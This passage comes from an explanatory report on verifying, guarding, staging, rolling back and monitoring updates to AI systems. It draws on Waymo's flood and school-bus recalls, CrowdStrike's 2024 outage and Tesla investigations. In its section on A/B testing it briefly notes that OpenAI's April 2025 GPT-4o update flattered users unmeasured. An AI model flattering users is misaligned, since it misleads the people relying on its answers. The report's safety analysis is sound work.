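The smallest total change that works is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. But the same weights also affect the outputs for other inputs. When x is 2, the output moves from −1 to about 0.07, although the fix did not require a change there. Making the smallest change to the weights limits such side effects but does not rule them out.

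The method can also repair a region containing infinitely many inputs. If a network classifies a clear image of a digit correctly but misclassifies a foggy version, the repair can cover every density of fog between the two. For networks made of simple on-off units, correcting a finite set of key points repairs the whole region. Finding those points is practical when the region is a line or a flat surface, which is a very small part of the space of possible images. The guarantee for this digit and this fog does not extend to another digit or to rain.

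Sotoudeh and Thakur found that their repairs carried over to similar inputs without much drawdown, their term for forgetting. Neither result is proven, so a team still needs its regression suite. *DeepProv* (2025), whose method offers no proof, illustrates that the accuracy lost on other inputs can vary a lot with the details of a repair. On handwritten digits altered to cause errors, one repair raised accuracy from 5.3% to 73.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits only from 97.7% to 97.1%. Another repair, aimed at a different kind of alteration and confined to one layer, lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 87.5%.

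### Why nobody can write down a school bus

Verification suits ACAS Xu because an engineer can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles. No range of pixel values defines "a stopped school bus with its stop arm out", so most properties for image networks start from one photograph and let each pixel change slightly. A proof of such a property could show that a small change in brightness will never make the software miss the bus in that photograph. It would not cover a photograph taken a metre to the left, where most of the pixels may be different.

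Some of the competition's problems describe more natural changes. One set, MetaRoom, covers camera movements, though its designers' example is a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The property to check is that a second network reads the distance correctly from the picture. The region has five dimensions instead of thousands, and the best tools resolved 20 of the 21 cases.

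Using an image generator to state properties about real objects is promising. The proof covers every picture the generator draws from the stated range of numbers, but those pictures may not include everything a camera would record on a wet street at dusk. To find out, the team has to compare them with a sample of real photographs.

### Guards that override the model

A runtime guard is a separate component that checks what a model is about to do and replaces the action if it breaks a rule. Because a guard can be much simpler than the model, engineers may be able to check its rule on every possible input. But a guard that keeps a car stopped for a school bus with its signals on must still detect those signals.

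In the invented fleet of 3,000 cars, which meets 540,000 stopped buses in a school year, suppose the driving model fails at one bus in 1,000 and the guard misses the signals at one in 1,000. If the two mistakes are unrelated, both happen at one bus in a million, or about once every two years. But a low sun may hide the lights from both the model and the guard. If the guard also misses the signals in a tenth of the cases where the model fails, the fleet passes 54 stopped buses a year. The team can estimate this overlap only by observing or simulating many encounters.

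Guards work best when they react to something easy to measure. A speed limiter that measures wheel rotation does not have to interpret a street scene. For text, Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems in which a small network screens sentences before a larger system handles them. Software turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and verification tools check whether the network correctly classifies every point in a box around the reworded versions. The two best tools determined whether this property held in all 1,080 cases, and it was false in 662. Some of the points where it fails may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A new wording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

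A guard's rule can also conflict with other rules. "Never move while a stop arm is out" could keep a car in the path of an ambulance or prevent it from obeying a police officer who waves it on. Each exception for such cases adds something the guard must detect and another way it could release the car by mistake. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from a similar conflict in August 2025, when a rule about making way for priority vehicles overrode the duty to wait.

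The guard also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes, and stopping is not always harmless. In early May 2026, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Stopping may have been right, since the car could not determine the water's depth, but a guard that stopped cars at every large puddle would block many streets.

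### Keeping cars away from floods

If a company can keep a system out of a situation without having to predict or recognise that situation, it has something close to a guarantee that the system won't fail there. For example, a chatbot without email access cannot send an email, whatever its weights are. Waymo's restriction on flooded roads was less certain, because someone had to predict where the floods would be.

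The restriction followed the failure of 20 April 2026, when floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo left the cause blank in its recall report to NHTSA. Its interim limits applied only when there was an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, so Waymo was promising only to reduce encounters with floods. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

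Nine days later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta while the interim limits were in force. AJC (2026), the website of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reported that a Waymo carrying one of its videographers, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over. It then drove into a flooded street at normal speed, and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Waymo said the storm was unpredicted and the flooding came before the official flash-flood advisory, although such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses. The company did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather forecast could predict.

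The interim remedy changed where and when the cars could drive, not how they respond to water, so The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* is a little misleading when it describes this as the failure of a software patch. Knudsen's account also suggests a different mechanism from the one in the recall. The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed down, but hers entered one flood at normal speed and may not have detected it. If so, a final remedy that made cars stop for water they detected would not have stopped hers.

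Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). A later AJC (2026) article reported that Atlanta's cars returned after a week. A complete pause prevents the failure only while it lasts, and it also stops every trip the cars would have made.

The same difficulty came back in the autumn. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo tracked a storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. By then one car had blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another was out of action. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water. Some of them may have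 been right to stop, so not all of these events necessarily count against the cars' handling of floods. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy for the flooded-road recall. Its limits on freeway driving had a similar gap that month, when three cars entered roadworks three days after the company had tightened those limits.

### When a bounded risk is enough

Guarantees are worth seeking even though they are hard to get. In a large fleet, even a small failure rate produces regular failures, and testing cannot show that failures are as rare as aviation requires. A low failure rate on ordinary messages also offers little protection against someone trying to misuse a chatbot, because that person looks for the messages it handles worst. A proof covers every input in its region, including the worst.

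However, a guarantee covers only what someone has stated exactly, and pursuing one can make the system worse. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make proofs about them easier. When the property allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network labelled 84% of test pictures correctly, and a solver could prove the property for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labelled only 57% correctly, and the solver could prove the property for 35%. A car that recognised far fewer buses would be more dangerous, even if it came with more proofs. Taking cars off the road also carries a risk, because their passengers may travel with human drivers instead, who also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the school-bus recall.

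For object recognition, the most anyone can offer at present is a measured limit on the failure rate. That limit should be stated as a number, and Waymo did not publish one for school buses. If a rule is simple enough to check on every input, developers should do that instead of relying on a measured limit.

### Safety cases, and what an update does to them

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It can combine proofs, tests and restrictions. For the invented fleet, a company might argue that its cars will pass no more than 27 stopped school buses a year.

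| Step in the argument | Evidence | After retraining the recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses active signals at no more than 1 bus in 20,000 | 60,000 representative tests with no misses | Needs new tests |
| Once it has recognised the signals, the car waits | A check of every combination of the rule's inputs | Still holds if the inputs mean the same |
| No answer from remote staff can override the rule | Inspection of the code | Still holds |
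| The fleet meets at most 540,000 stopped buses a year | Trip records | Still holds until the fleet grows or moves |

The first step limits the whole argument. Even if the other steps are certain, the tests behind the first are consistent with up to 27 failures a year, and that limit has only 95% confidence. Setting out the steps is much more informative than reporting "successful validation", because the reader can see which step to question.

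An update can leave a step in a safety argument unsupported even when nobody edits the argument. The team has to trace which evidence relied on the changed part, and this works only for assumptions that someone wrote down. Waymo's rule about making way for buses relied on the assumption that the software could tell when a bus was about to move. If a safety case had listed that assumption, the engineers who changed the predictions in August 2025 would have had a reason to re-examine the rule.

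A proof about a network applies to only one set of weights, so the company must run the solver again after retraining. Running it on all 186 questions about ACAS Xu takes at most six hours, whereas building a new record of safe driving takes months or years. Properties that engineers can state exactly therefore have a considerable practical advantage for a fleet with frequent updates. Provable repairs also need to be checked again after later training, which may undo them.

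Evidence about a guard can become outdated even if the guard stays the same. Suppose retraining halves the driving model's failure rate, from one bus in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but most of the remaining failures now happen in low sun. If the guard misses the signals in half of all the remaining failures, the car passes one bus in 4,000. The fleet would then pass 135 buses a year instead of 54, although the new model fails less often on its own.

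## Staged rollout and what each stage can detect

A test suite runs on inputs that a team chose. In a staged rollout, a company first releases an update to part of the fleet, where it runs on inputs from users and roads. This can reveal failures that the tests missed, and it limits how many people those failures affect before the company reacts.

### Ways to release an update gradually

In shadow running, the new version receives the same inputs as the old one but controls nothing. On a car, it would process the camera images and plan a path while the old version steers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, describes the equivalent for a website, where the site sends a copy of each request to the new version and discards the answer. The whole fleet can take part because the new version's output is never used and so can't hurt anyone. In the invented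 fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet one stopped school bus a day, the new version would process 3,000 bus encounters on its first day. If its output differed from the old version's in 2% of them, people would have 60 cases a day to review.

During shadow running, though, the new version's decisions don't affect how the car drives. If it would have waited for a bus and the old version drove on, the next camera images come from the old version's drive. Shadow running therefore works well for finding buses that the new software doesn't recognise, but it reveals little about what the car would do ten seconds after a wrong decision.

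A canary release puts the new version in control of a small part of the fleet for a limited time. A percentage rollout then extends it to more of the fleet in steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from Uber with steps of 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100% of users, each lasting a day. A geographic rollout updates one city or region at a time.

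In any staged rollout, the company has to count failures separately for each version. In an example from Google, a new version fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which engineers could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Outsiders usually can't separate the versions. When Austin's school district counted violations during the rollout of Waymo's school-bus fix, it had no way to know which cars already had the new software.

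### How an A/B test differs

Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". The methods are much the same, since both compare two versions running at the same time, but their purposes differ. An A/B test shows whether a new version does better on measures its makers have chosen. Zhao and colleagues at Uber use a staged rollout to find out whether a change is making something worse, so they watch crashes and failed logins and stop the rollout if these rise. A company that runs only an A/B test may never look for harm. For example, OpenAI's test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update showed that users liked the new version but did not measure flattery.

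Checking results continuously raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance each time someone looks, and a team that looks every hour for a week looks 168 times. The Uber engineers used a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each look so that the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. In their trials, the test still gave too many false alarms until they accounted for the dependence between one person's repeated visits. Data from thirty cars that pass the same few bus stops every morning would have the same problem.

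### How long a small stage takes to find a failure

Suppose an update to the hypothetical fleet has a fault that makes its cars pass one in every 1,000 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In a 1% stage, 30 cars encounter a total of 30 stopped school buses a day, so reaching 3,000 encounters takes 100 school days, more than half the school year. The full fleet would reach that number in one day.

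| Share of fleet updated | Stopped buses met a day | School days to see a 1-in-100 failure | To see a 1-in-1,000 failure | To see a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 150 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 20% | 600 | Under 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 50% | 1,500 | Under 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 100% | 3,000 | Under 1 | 1 | 10 |

If a rollout spent one day at each of Uber's steps, the updated cars would meet 2,280 buses before the update reached every car. That would give a 90% chance of revealing the 1-in-1,000 failure, but most of that chance comes from the day at 50%. The day at 1% has only a 3% chance of revealing it.

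Staging limits the failures that follow the first one, but it does not reduce the number it takes to discover a fault. Whether 30 cars or 3,000 have the update, the first failure comes after about 1,000 buses on average. If the company then takes two days to recognise the failure and withdraw the update, the full fleet would pass about six more buses in that time, and the 1% stage would probably pass none. With a fault that makes cars pass one bus in ten, the figures would be 600 and six. A small stage therefore protects well against a bad fault but only a little against a mild one.

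Detecting a change in a failure rate takes much longer than seeing a first failure. If the old version passes one bus in 1,000 and the new one passes two in 1,000, the company needs about 23,500 encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Collecting that many would take more than four school years with 1% of the fleet on the new version, but 16 school days with half the fleet on each version.

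Chatbots have far more exposure. In the earlier ChatGPT example, the failure that occurs once in ten million messages would still happen about once a week in a 1% stage. But a person or an automatic grader would have to recognise it among about 12 million other answers.

### What staging catches and what it misses

Staging works best on failures that are frequent, quickly visible and evenly spread across the fleet, as crashes and failed requests often are. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. That is a large benefit for little effort, but by this estimate three-quarters of incidents would still happen.

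A staged rollout can miss rare failures for the reasons in the table. Whether it catches a local failure depends on where the company starts. Suppose a fault appears only in a city with a tenth of the fleet, where cars pass one bus in 100. If the rollout starts with that city's 300 cars, the failure will probably show on the first day, but if it starts in another city, the failure will never show there. A random 1% of the whole fleet would include three cars in the affected city, and they would need about 100 school days to reveal the fault. Because a trial in a few cities can miss faults that occur only elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues warn that releasing a feature everywhere after such a trial is risky.

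A staged rollout misses seasonal failures if its stages end before the season starts. A rollout in July exposes the update to hardly any school buses, and one in a dry month exposes it to no floods. The early stages can miss a failure even during the school term. Waymo's August 2025 release had already reached most of the fleet before the first school-bus violation that the company tied to it.

Some failures appear only when many copies run at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car occasionally requests confirmation first. The cars got through 7,000 dark signals, but some froze and caused traffic jams. A rollout stage of 30 cars would probably not have encountered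 a blackout. If it had, 30 cars would have sent few enough requests to get quick answers, but a whole city's fleet may send too many.

A stage also can't reveal a failure that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts, however many users it includes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time under two settings and, by mistake, under the Extended setting too, which people choose for harder problems. OpenAI announced the correction 25 days later, on 4 February. Each answer would have looked normal, and only a comparison of many answers, or of thinking times, would have shown the loss.

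### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection rules for its Falcon sensor, a program on customers' computers that watches for attacks. More than 8 million Windows computers then repeatedly crashed and restarted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The rules were not a learned model, but how they passed their tests is relevant to updating any fleet.

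CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that could refer to 21 values when the sensor supplied only 20. A rule that used the 21st value would make the sensor read past the end of its list, and because the sensor runs in the core of Windows, that crashed the whole computer. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position, which accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The validator, a program that checks each rules file before release, was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it approved the file.

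Earlier successful releases also gave false reassurance. CrowdStrike had released four sets of these rules to the whole fleet between March and April, and all had worked. But they too had wildcards in the 21st position, so their success provided no evidence about the fault. A staged rollout of those four sets would not have found it either.

A staged rollout of the July file would have caught the crash, because any computer whose sensor had the mismatch crashed at the next routine message between Windows programs. If CrowdStrike had started with one computer in a thousand, about 8,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. The company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, beginning with its own computers, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. It did not stage the rules files, which it treated as configuration rather than code. Customers could not delay the rules files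 either, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates*.

CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of the list, corrected the number of values, and added tests that use every field without a wildcard. Engineers can confirm the first two changes by reading the code, so CrowdStrike's statement that this exact scenario can't recur is credible. Rules files now go first to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups. The company waits and collects data between steps, and customers can choose when and where to take an update.

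### Releasing a safety fix quickly or slowly

A staged rollout is harder to justify when the update is a safety fix, because the rest of the fleet still has the known fault while the company watches a small group of updated cars. But if the company updates every car at once, any new fault also reaches every car.

Suppose the known fault makes the invented fleet pass one stopped bus in 1,000, or three a day, and the fix removes it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the fix has added a new fault, and that the company would take two days to recognise the new fault and withdraw the update. The company can update the whole fleet today, or update 1% of it and wait ten school days before updating the rest.

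| Expected failures | All cars at once | 1% of cars for ten days first |
|---|---|---|
| From the known fault | 0 | 30 |
| From a new fault that fails at 1 bus in 100 | 6 | 0.06 |
| From a new fault that fails at 1 bus in 10 | 60 | 0.6 |

Fast release does less harm when:

(chance of a new fault) × (its failure rate) × (days to withdraw it) < (known failure rate) × (days of delay)

The size of the fleet doesn't affect the comparison. With these numbers, releasing at once is better unless the new fault would make cars pass more than about one bus in 20. The calculation leaves out the known failures that would return if the company withdrew the fix. Including them would add two or three failures to the total for a fast release.

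The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the fix has only an even chance of working, the expected harm from delay halves and the break-even point moves to one bus in 40. If each new failure would do ten times as much harm as an old one, the break-even point moves to one in 200. A new fault that took 25 days to recognise would also weigh against releasing at once, but a ten-day stage would not catch it.

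A short stage is often best. With 30 cars, one day gives a 96% chance of seeing a fault that causes a failure at one bus in ten. With two more days allowed for recognising the fault, the stage results in about nine known failures instead of 30, and it protects against the outcomes that would make a fast release disastrous.

### Pausing the service meanwhile

A company can avoid the choice by keeping its cars out of the dangerous situation until the fix is ready. If the restriction works, the known failures stop, and the only loss from a slow rollout is missed trips. The restriction can go out quickly because it doesn't change how a car drives. On the day one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo limited where its fleet could go in bad weather. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company began a recall four days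 later.

Restrictions often let through some of the cases they are meant to block, as the later floods and freeway closures showed. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), Koopman objects that after its trouble with floods, school buses and freeway roadworks, Waymo kept operating, relying on a quick fix, and then had more incidents. He thinks it should have stopped to investigate after the first freeway event on 11 April, before the five on 19 April. An early halt would have prevented those five, and Waymo would have lost little by suspending freeway trips for a week. His wider doubt about quick fixes is harder to assess. Fixes that work rarely make the news, so we can't calculate a failure rate from three known failures, though, as he points out, some failed fixes may also have gone unreported.

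### Waymo's fix for police hand signals

Waymo's recall 26E087, over the car that moved off after losing sight of a police officer's signal, was much slower. The crash is probably the one in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report on a collision at an Austin junction, although the copy does not show the exact day. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph, the other car had entered the junction at an officer's direction, and nobody reported an injury.

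Waymo began sending out the new software in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. It filed the recall on 19 November, when every car already had the fix.

| Waymo's change | Event that prompted it | First cars updated | Last cars updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on driving near floods | 20 April 2026 | 20 April | 20 April |
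| Freeway roadworks software | 18 May 2026 | 16 June | 29 June |
| Police hand-signal software | 8 May 2026 | Mid-September | 6 November |

The 2025 school-bus hotfix took 12 days to reach the fleet, about as long as the roadworks software. The hand-signal update took more than seven weeks, but most of the 26 weeks between the crash and the last car's update had passed before the first car was updated. Waymo has not explained the delay. AutoSpies mentions talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, but these may have delayed the filing more than they delayed the software.

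By the calculation above, a slow rollout is easier to defend here than it would have been for school buses. Waymo has described one crash from this cause, in a period when its cars probably drove more than 50 million miles, whereas Austin's cameras alone recorded more than one school-bus violation a week. But cars may have started moving against an officer's signal many times without hitting anything, and Waymo has not published a count of those cases. Hogan notes that Waymo also kept its city service running. Avoiding every officer would have been difficult, since police often start directing traffic without notice.

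The same rarity limits what the seven weeks could show. Suppose each car in the invented fleet meets an officer directing traffic once a week and loses sight of the officer one time in 20. The whole fleet would then lose sight of an officer 150 times a week, and the cars in a 1% stage would do so once or twice. That stage could detect whether the update made cars brake for no reason, but it could hardly confirm that the fix worked.

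### Who goes first

Early stages put more risk on some people than on others. A rider may have agreed to travel in a driverless car, but a child getting off a bus has not agreed to be near one, and neither knows which version the car is running. Choosing cars at random across the fleet spreads the risk thinly, while a rollout by place concentrates it in one city. A company that always started in the same city would be treating its residents as permanent testers. When the update is a safety fix, the unfairness falls instead on the people who get it last, because they live with the known fault longest.

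Using volunteers makes the early stages fairer, and OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to offer some updates to volunteers first. But volunteers may not resemble the people an update is most likely to harm. Someone who signs up to test a chatbot may be less likely to take its flattery seriously than someone who turns to it in distress. CrowdStrike now lets customers delay updates, which protects those who wait, but only if others install them first.

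### How AI companies stage their releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages in the summer of 2026, at first because the US government asked it to. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government, as quoted by 9to5Mac. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of computing to attack its own model and planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. On 9 July, OpenAI began rolling the model out in ChatGPT, but only to users on paid plans.

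The preview gave OpenAI time to test and let partners find ordinary faults. It could reveal little about misuse, because vetted partners are the people least likely to attempt it. Misuse was a central concern with a model this good at finding security flaws. Paying users also differ from free ones, so a month without notable problems on paid plans is weaker evidence about what will happen when everyone has access.

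Changes to the software around a model can get less scrutiny than a new model. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its coding tool, without changing the model's weights, and received complaints about the tool's quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described different symptoms. One change, made on 16 April, added an instruction to keep answers short. The Decoder reports that a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

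Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September.

Gradual release made the Claude Code faults harder to diagnose, because three partial rollouts together looked like a slow general decline. Google advises running only one canary at a time to avoid this kind of confusion. Uber runs many at once, but each is a separate experiment with its own randomly chosen groups, so engineers can link a drop to one change. Anthropic now requires every change to Claude Code's built-in instructions to pass a broad test suite. It also says more of its staff will use the exact public version, since a first stage among employees reveals little if they use a different build.

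### Rolling back

A rollback to the previous version works best when the company has decided in advance what will trigger it, because people who have worked on an update for months tend to explain away the first bad signs. The trigger can be a crash, an error rate well above that of the cars or users still on the old version, or a report that someone judges serious enough.

A stricter trigger for withdrawing updates lets fewer bad ones through but also withdraws more good ones. Suppose the old version drives past one in every 1,000 stopped buses, and a stage covering 1% of the fleet encounters 300 stopped buses in ten days.

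| Rule for withdrawing the update | Chance of withdrawing a version no worse than the old one | Chance of withdrawing a version ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| After one failure | 26% | 95% |
| After two failures | 4% | 80% |

For a failure that could kill a child, the first rule is clearly better, since an unnecessary withdrawal costs only time.

Rollback can be quick when the company runs the software on its own computers. In January 2026 a faulty deployment reduced the computing capacity available to two Claude models, and Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that service was normal again within about four hours. Errors like these are obvious, but a drop in answer quality can last longer. In August 2025 a change to the software that runs the models made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic notice that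 the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic then found that the same change had affected Opus 4.0 and rolled it back there too.

Rolling back an update doesn't undo the effects it has already had. CrowdStrike soon withdrew its faulty file, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. But a computer that crashes every time it starts can't reliably download a correction, and it took until 29 July, ten days after the release, for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

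Rolling back can also be unsafe if other parts of the system have changed in the meantime. Suppose the library moves its closures to a new calendar format in the same week as it updates its chatbot. The old chatbot can't read the new format, so after a rollback it would tell visitors that the library is open every day. A car's old software may also expect the old maps, or send its remote staff questions that their new screens no longer show. Nobody has tested the old model with the new surroundings, a combination much like the mix of old and new features that sent Waymo's cars past school buses. And if the update was a safety fix, rolling it back restores the original fault, so taking the cars off the affected roads may be safer than running either version.

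Keeping updates small makes rollback safer because there is less to reverse. Google also describes keeping two complete copies of a service, one active and one in reserve, so that engineers can roll back by redirecting traffic. This requires twice the computing resources, and the reserve copy stays usable only if it works with current data. Before releasing an update, a team can check this by rerunning the regression suite on the old version with the new maps, calendars and procedures.

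## Monitoring after release, and deciding whether the fix worked

Monitoring means measuring how often a failure happens in use. It requires a count of failures, a measure of exposure, and a way of noticing failures. For the invented fleet, the company needs to know how many stopped school buses its cars passed, how many they encountered, and which log, camera or witness would have recorded a pass. A mistake in any of these can make a useless fix look effective, or the reverse.

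### Failures that nobody counts

Between 2022 and 2026, NHTSA investigated "phantom braking", in which Tesla cars slowed suddenly on fast roads with nothing in front of them. Complaints to the agency covered 1,182 incidents, while Tesla's records held 25,731, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). All sources together held 25,900 incidents without duplicates, so NHTSA would have seen fewer than one in twenty from complaints alone.

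A company can miss failures too. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person supervises. NHTSA has been investigating its crashes in sun glare and other poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla told the agency that limits in its own data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

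Late reports make the most recent months look the safest. In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of how promptly Tesla reports crashes, announced in *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Some reports had arrived "several months or more" after the crash, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). If every report takes four months to arrive, a fix released four months ago will seem to have stopped all crashes, even if it had no effect.

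A detector can also miss failures if it shares the weakness that causes them. Full Self-Driving relies only on cameras, and the same system has to detect when visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the poor visibility, or it gave no warning until just before the impact. In some of them it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If Tesla searched its logs for visibility warnings, it would miss the drives on which visibility was poor but the system gave no warning. Waymo's Critic, which shares a model with the driving software, carries a similar risk, but a camera on a school bus does not.

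Publicity changes how many people report a failure. NHTSA had 99 complaints about phantom braking by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, and it noted that complaints rose around public events such as a recall, the opening of its own investigation and media coverage. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, when attention was high. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The investigation covered only cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, so fleet growth did not distort these numbers. But some owners may have lost interest in complaining, and others may have stopped using the feature. A drop this large and lasting probably reflects a real improvement, but the reports don't show how much of it came from the updates. NHTSA closed the investigation mainly because the braking posed little danger and it had found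 no collisions.

Exposure is often the hardest number to get. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. Electrek (2026) reports 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, out of "millions of sessions". The rate is about one incident in 12,600 sessions if that means two million, and one in 126,000 if it means 20 million. The agency cited the low frequency and severity of the incidents and Tesla's software fixes as reasons for closing the investigation, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. A vague denominator may be good enough for scraped bumpers and garage doors, but not for failures involving school buses, where a tenfold difference in the rate could decide whether the cars should be on the road.

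### Comparing failures before and after a fix

Suppose the invented fleet passed 12 stopped buses in the 8 weeks before a fix and 15 in the 50 weeks after it. Most of the failures came after the fix, yet the weekly rate fell by 80%, from 1.5 to 0.3. These periods roughly match those in Waymo's school-bus case, where the remedy came about 8 weeks after the first violation that Waymo tied to its August 2025 release, and NHTSA opened its recall query another 50 weeks later. NHTSA's observation that most incidents came after the remedy could therefore be true whether the rate of incidents fell sharply or not at all.

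Small counts vary by chance, so the 80% needs a margin of error. For a ratio of two rates, statisticians work with the logarithm, whose standard error depends only on the two counts:

√(1/12 + 1/15) ≈ 0.39

The ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.2. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 2.1. The interval therefore runs from 0.09 to 0.43, a fall of between 57% and 91%. The fix very probably helped, but the company can't say whether it removed a little over half the problem or nearly all of it. The interval would be wider if several cars had passed the same bus, because their failures would not be independent.

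The share of school days and the size of the fleet may also have changed. Suppose the 8 weeks were all in term but 14 of the 50 weeks were school holidays, and the fleet grew from 3,000 cars to an average of 4,500. Each car still meets one stopped bus per school day.

| Exposure measured in | Before the fix | After the fix | Fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 8 | 50 | 80% |
| Weeks of term | 8 | 36 | 72% |
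| Weeks multiplied by cars | 24,000 | 225,000 | 87% |
| Stopped buses met | 120,000 | 810,000 | 81% |

Ignoring the holidays makes the fix look better than it was, and ignoring the growth makes it look worse, though in this example the two errors nearly cancel by luck. The last row is the best measure because a car can fail only when it meets a bus.

The comparison also assumes that the company notices the same share of failures in both periods. Suppose it noticed 80% before the fix, while police and reporters were paying attention, and 20% afterwards. Then the 12 failures recorded before the fix represent 15 real ones, the 15 recorded after it represent 75, and the weekly rate fell by only 20%.

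Companies tend to fix whatever has recently gone wrong most often, and this can make a useless fix look good. If a company tracks 50 failure modes, each of which causes one failure every 8 weeks on average, then in any 8 weeks about one of the 50 will cause four or more failures by chance. Even if the company's fix does nothing, that failure mode will most likely drop back to about one failure in the next 8 weeks, an apparent improvement of 75%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It could easily explain a fall from four failures to one, but it can't explain the school-bus example, because a steady rate of 0.3 failures a week would produce 12 failures in 8 weeks only about once in 120,000 tries.

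It is better to compare cars with and without the update over the same weeks, because season, publicity and traffic then affect both groups. This comparison is possible only while some cars still run the old version, so the company has to plan it before the rollout ends.

### When to stop watching

A company won't want to wait 50 weeks for an answer, but checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false success, just as it raises the chance of a false alarm during a rollout. If a fleet fails once every three weeks on average and never improves, a ten-week period chosen in advance has less than a 4% chance of containing no failures. But the chance of ten straight weeks without a failure somewhere in 50 weeks is about 44%, and a company that waits for such a stretch can truthfully report it.

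A sequential test like Uber's guards against this, because the company sets in advance what will end it. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s in which the user names two failure rates, one for a fix that did nothing and one for a fix that worked. Suppose the company chooses 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. After the fleet has met N stopped buses and passed k of them, the results are more likely under the lower rate than under the higher one by a factor of about:

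L = (1/5)^k × e^(0.00008 × N)

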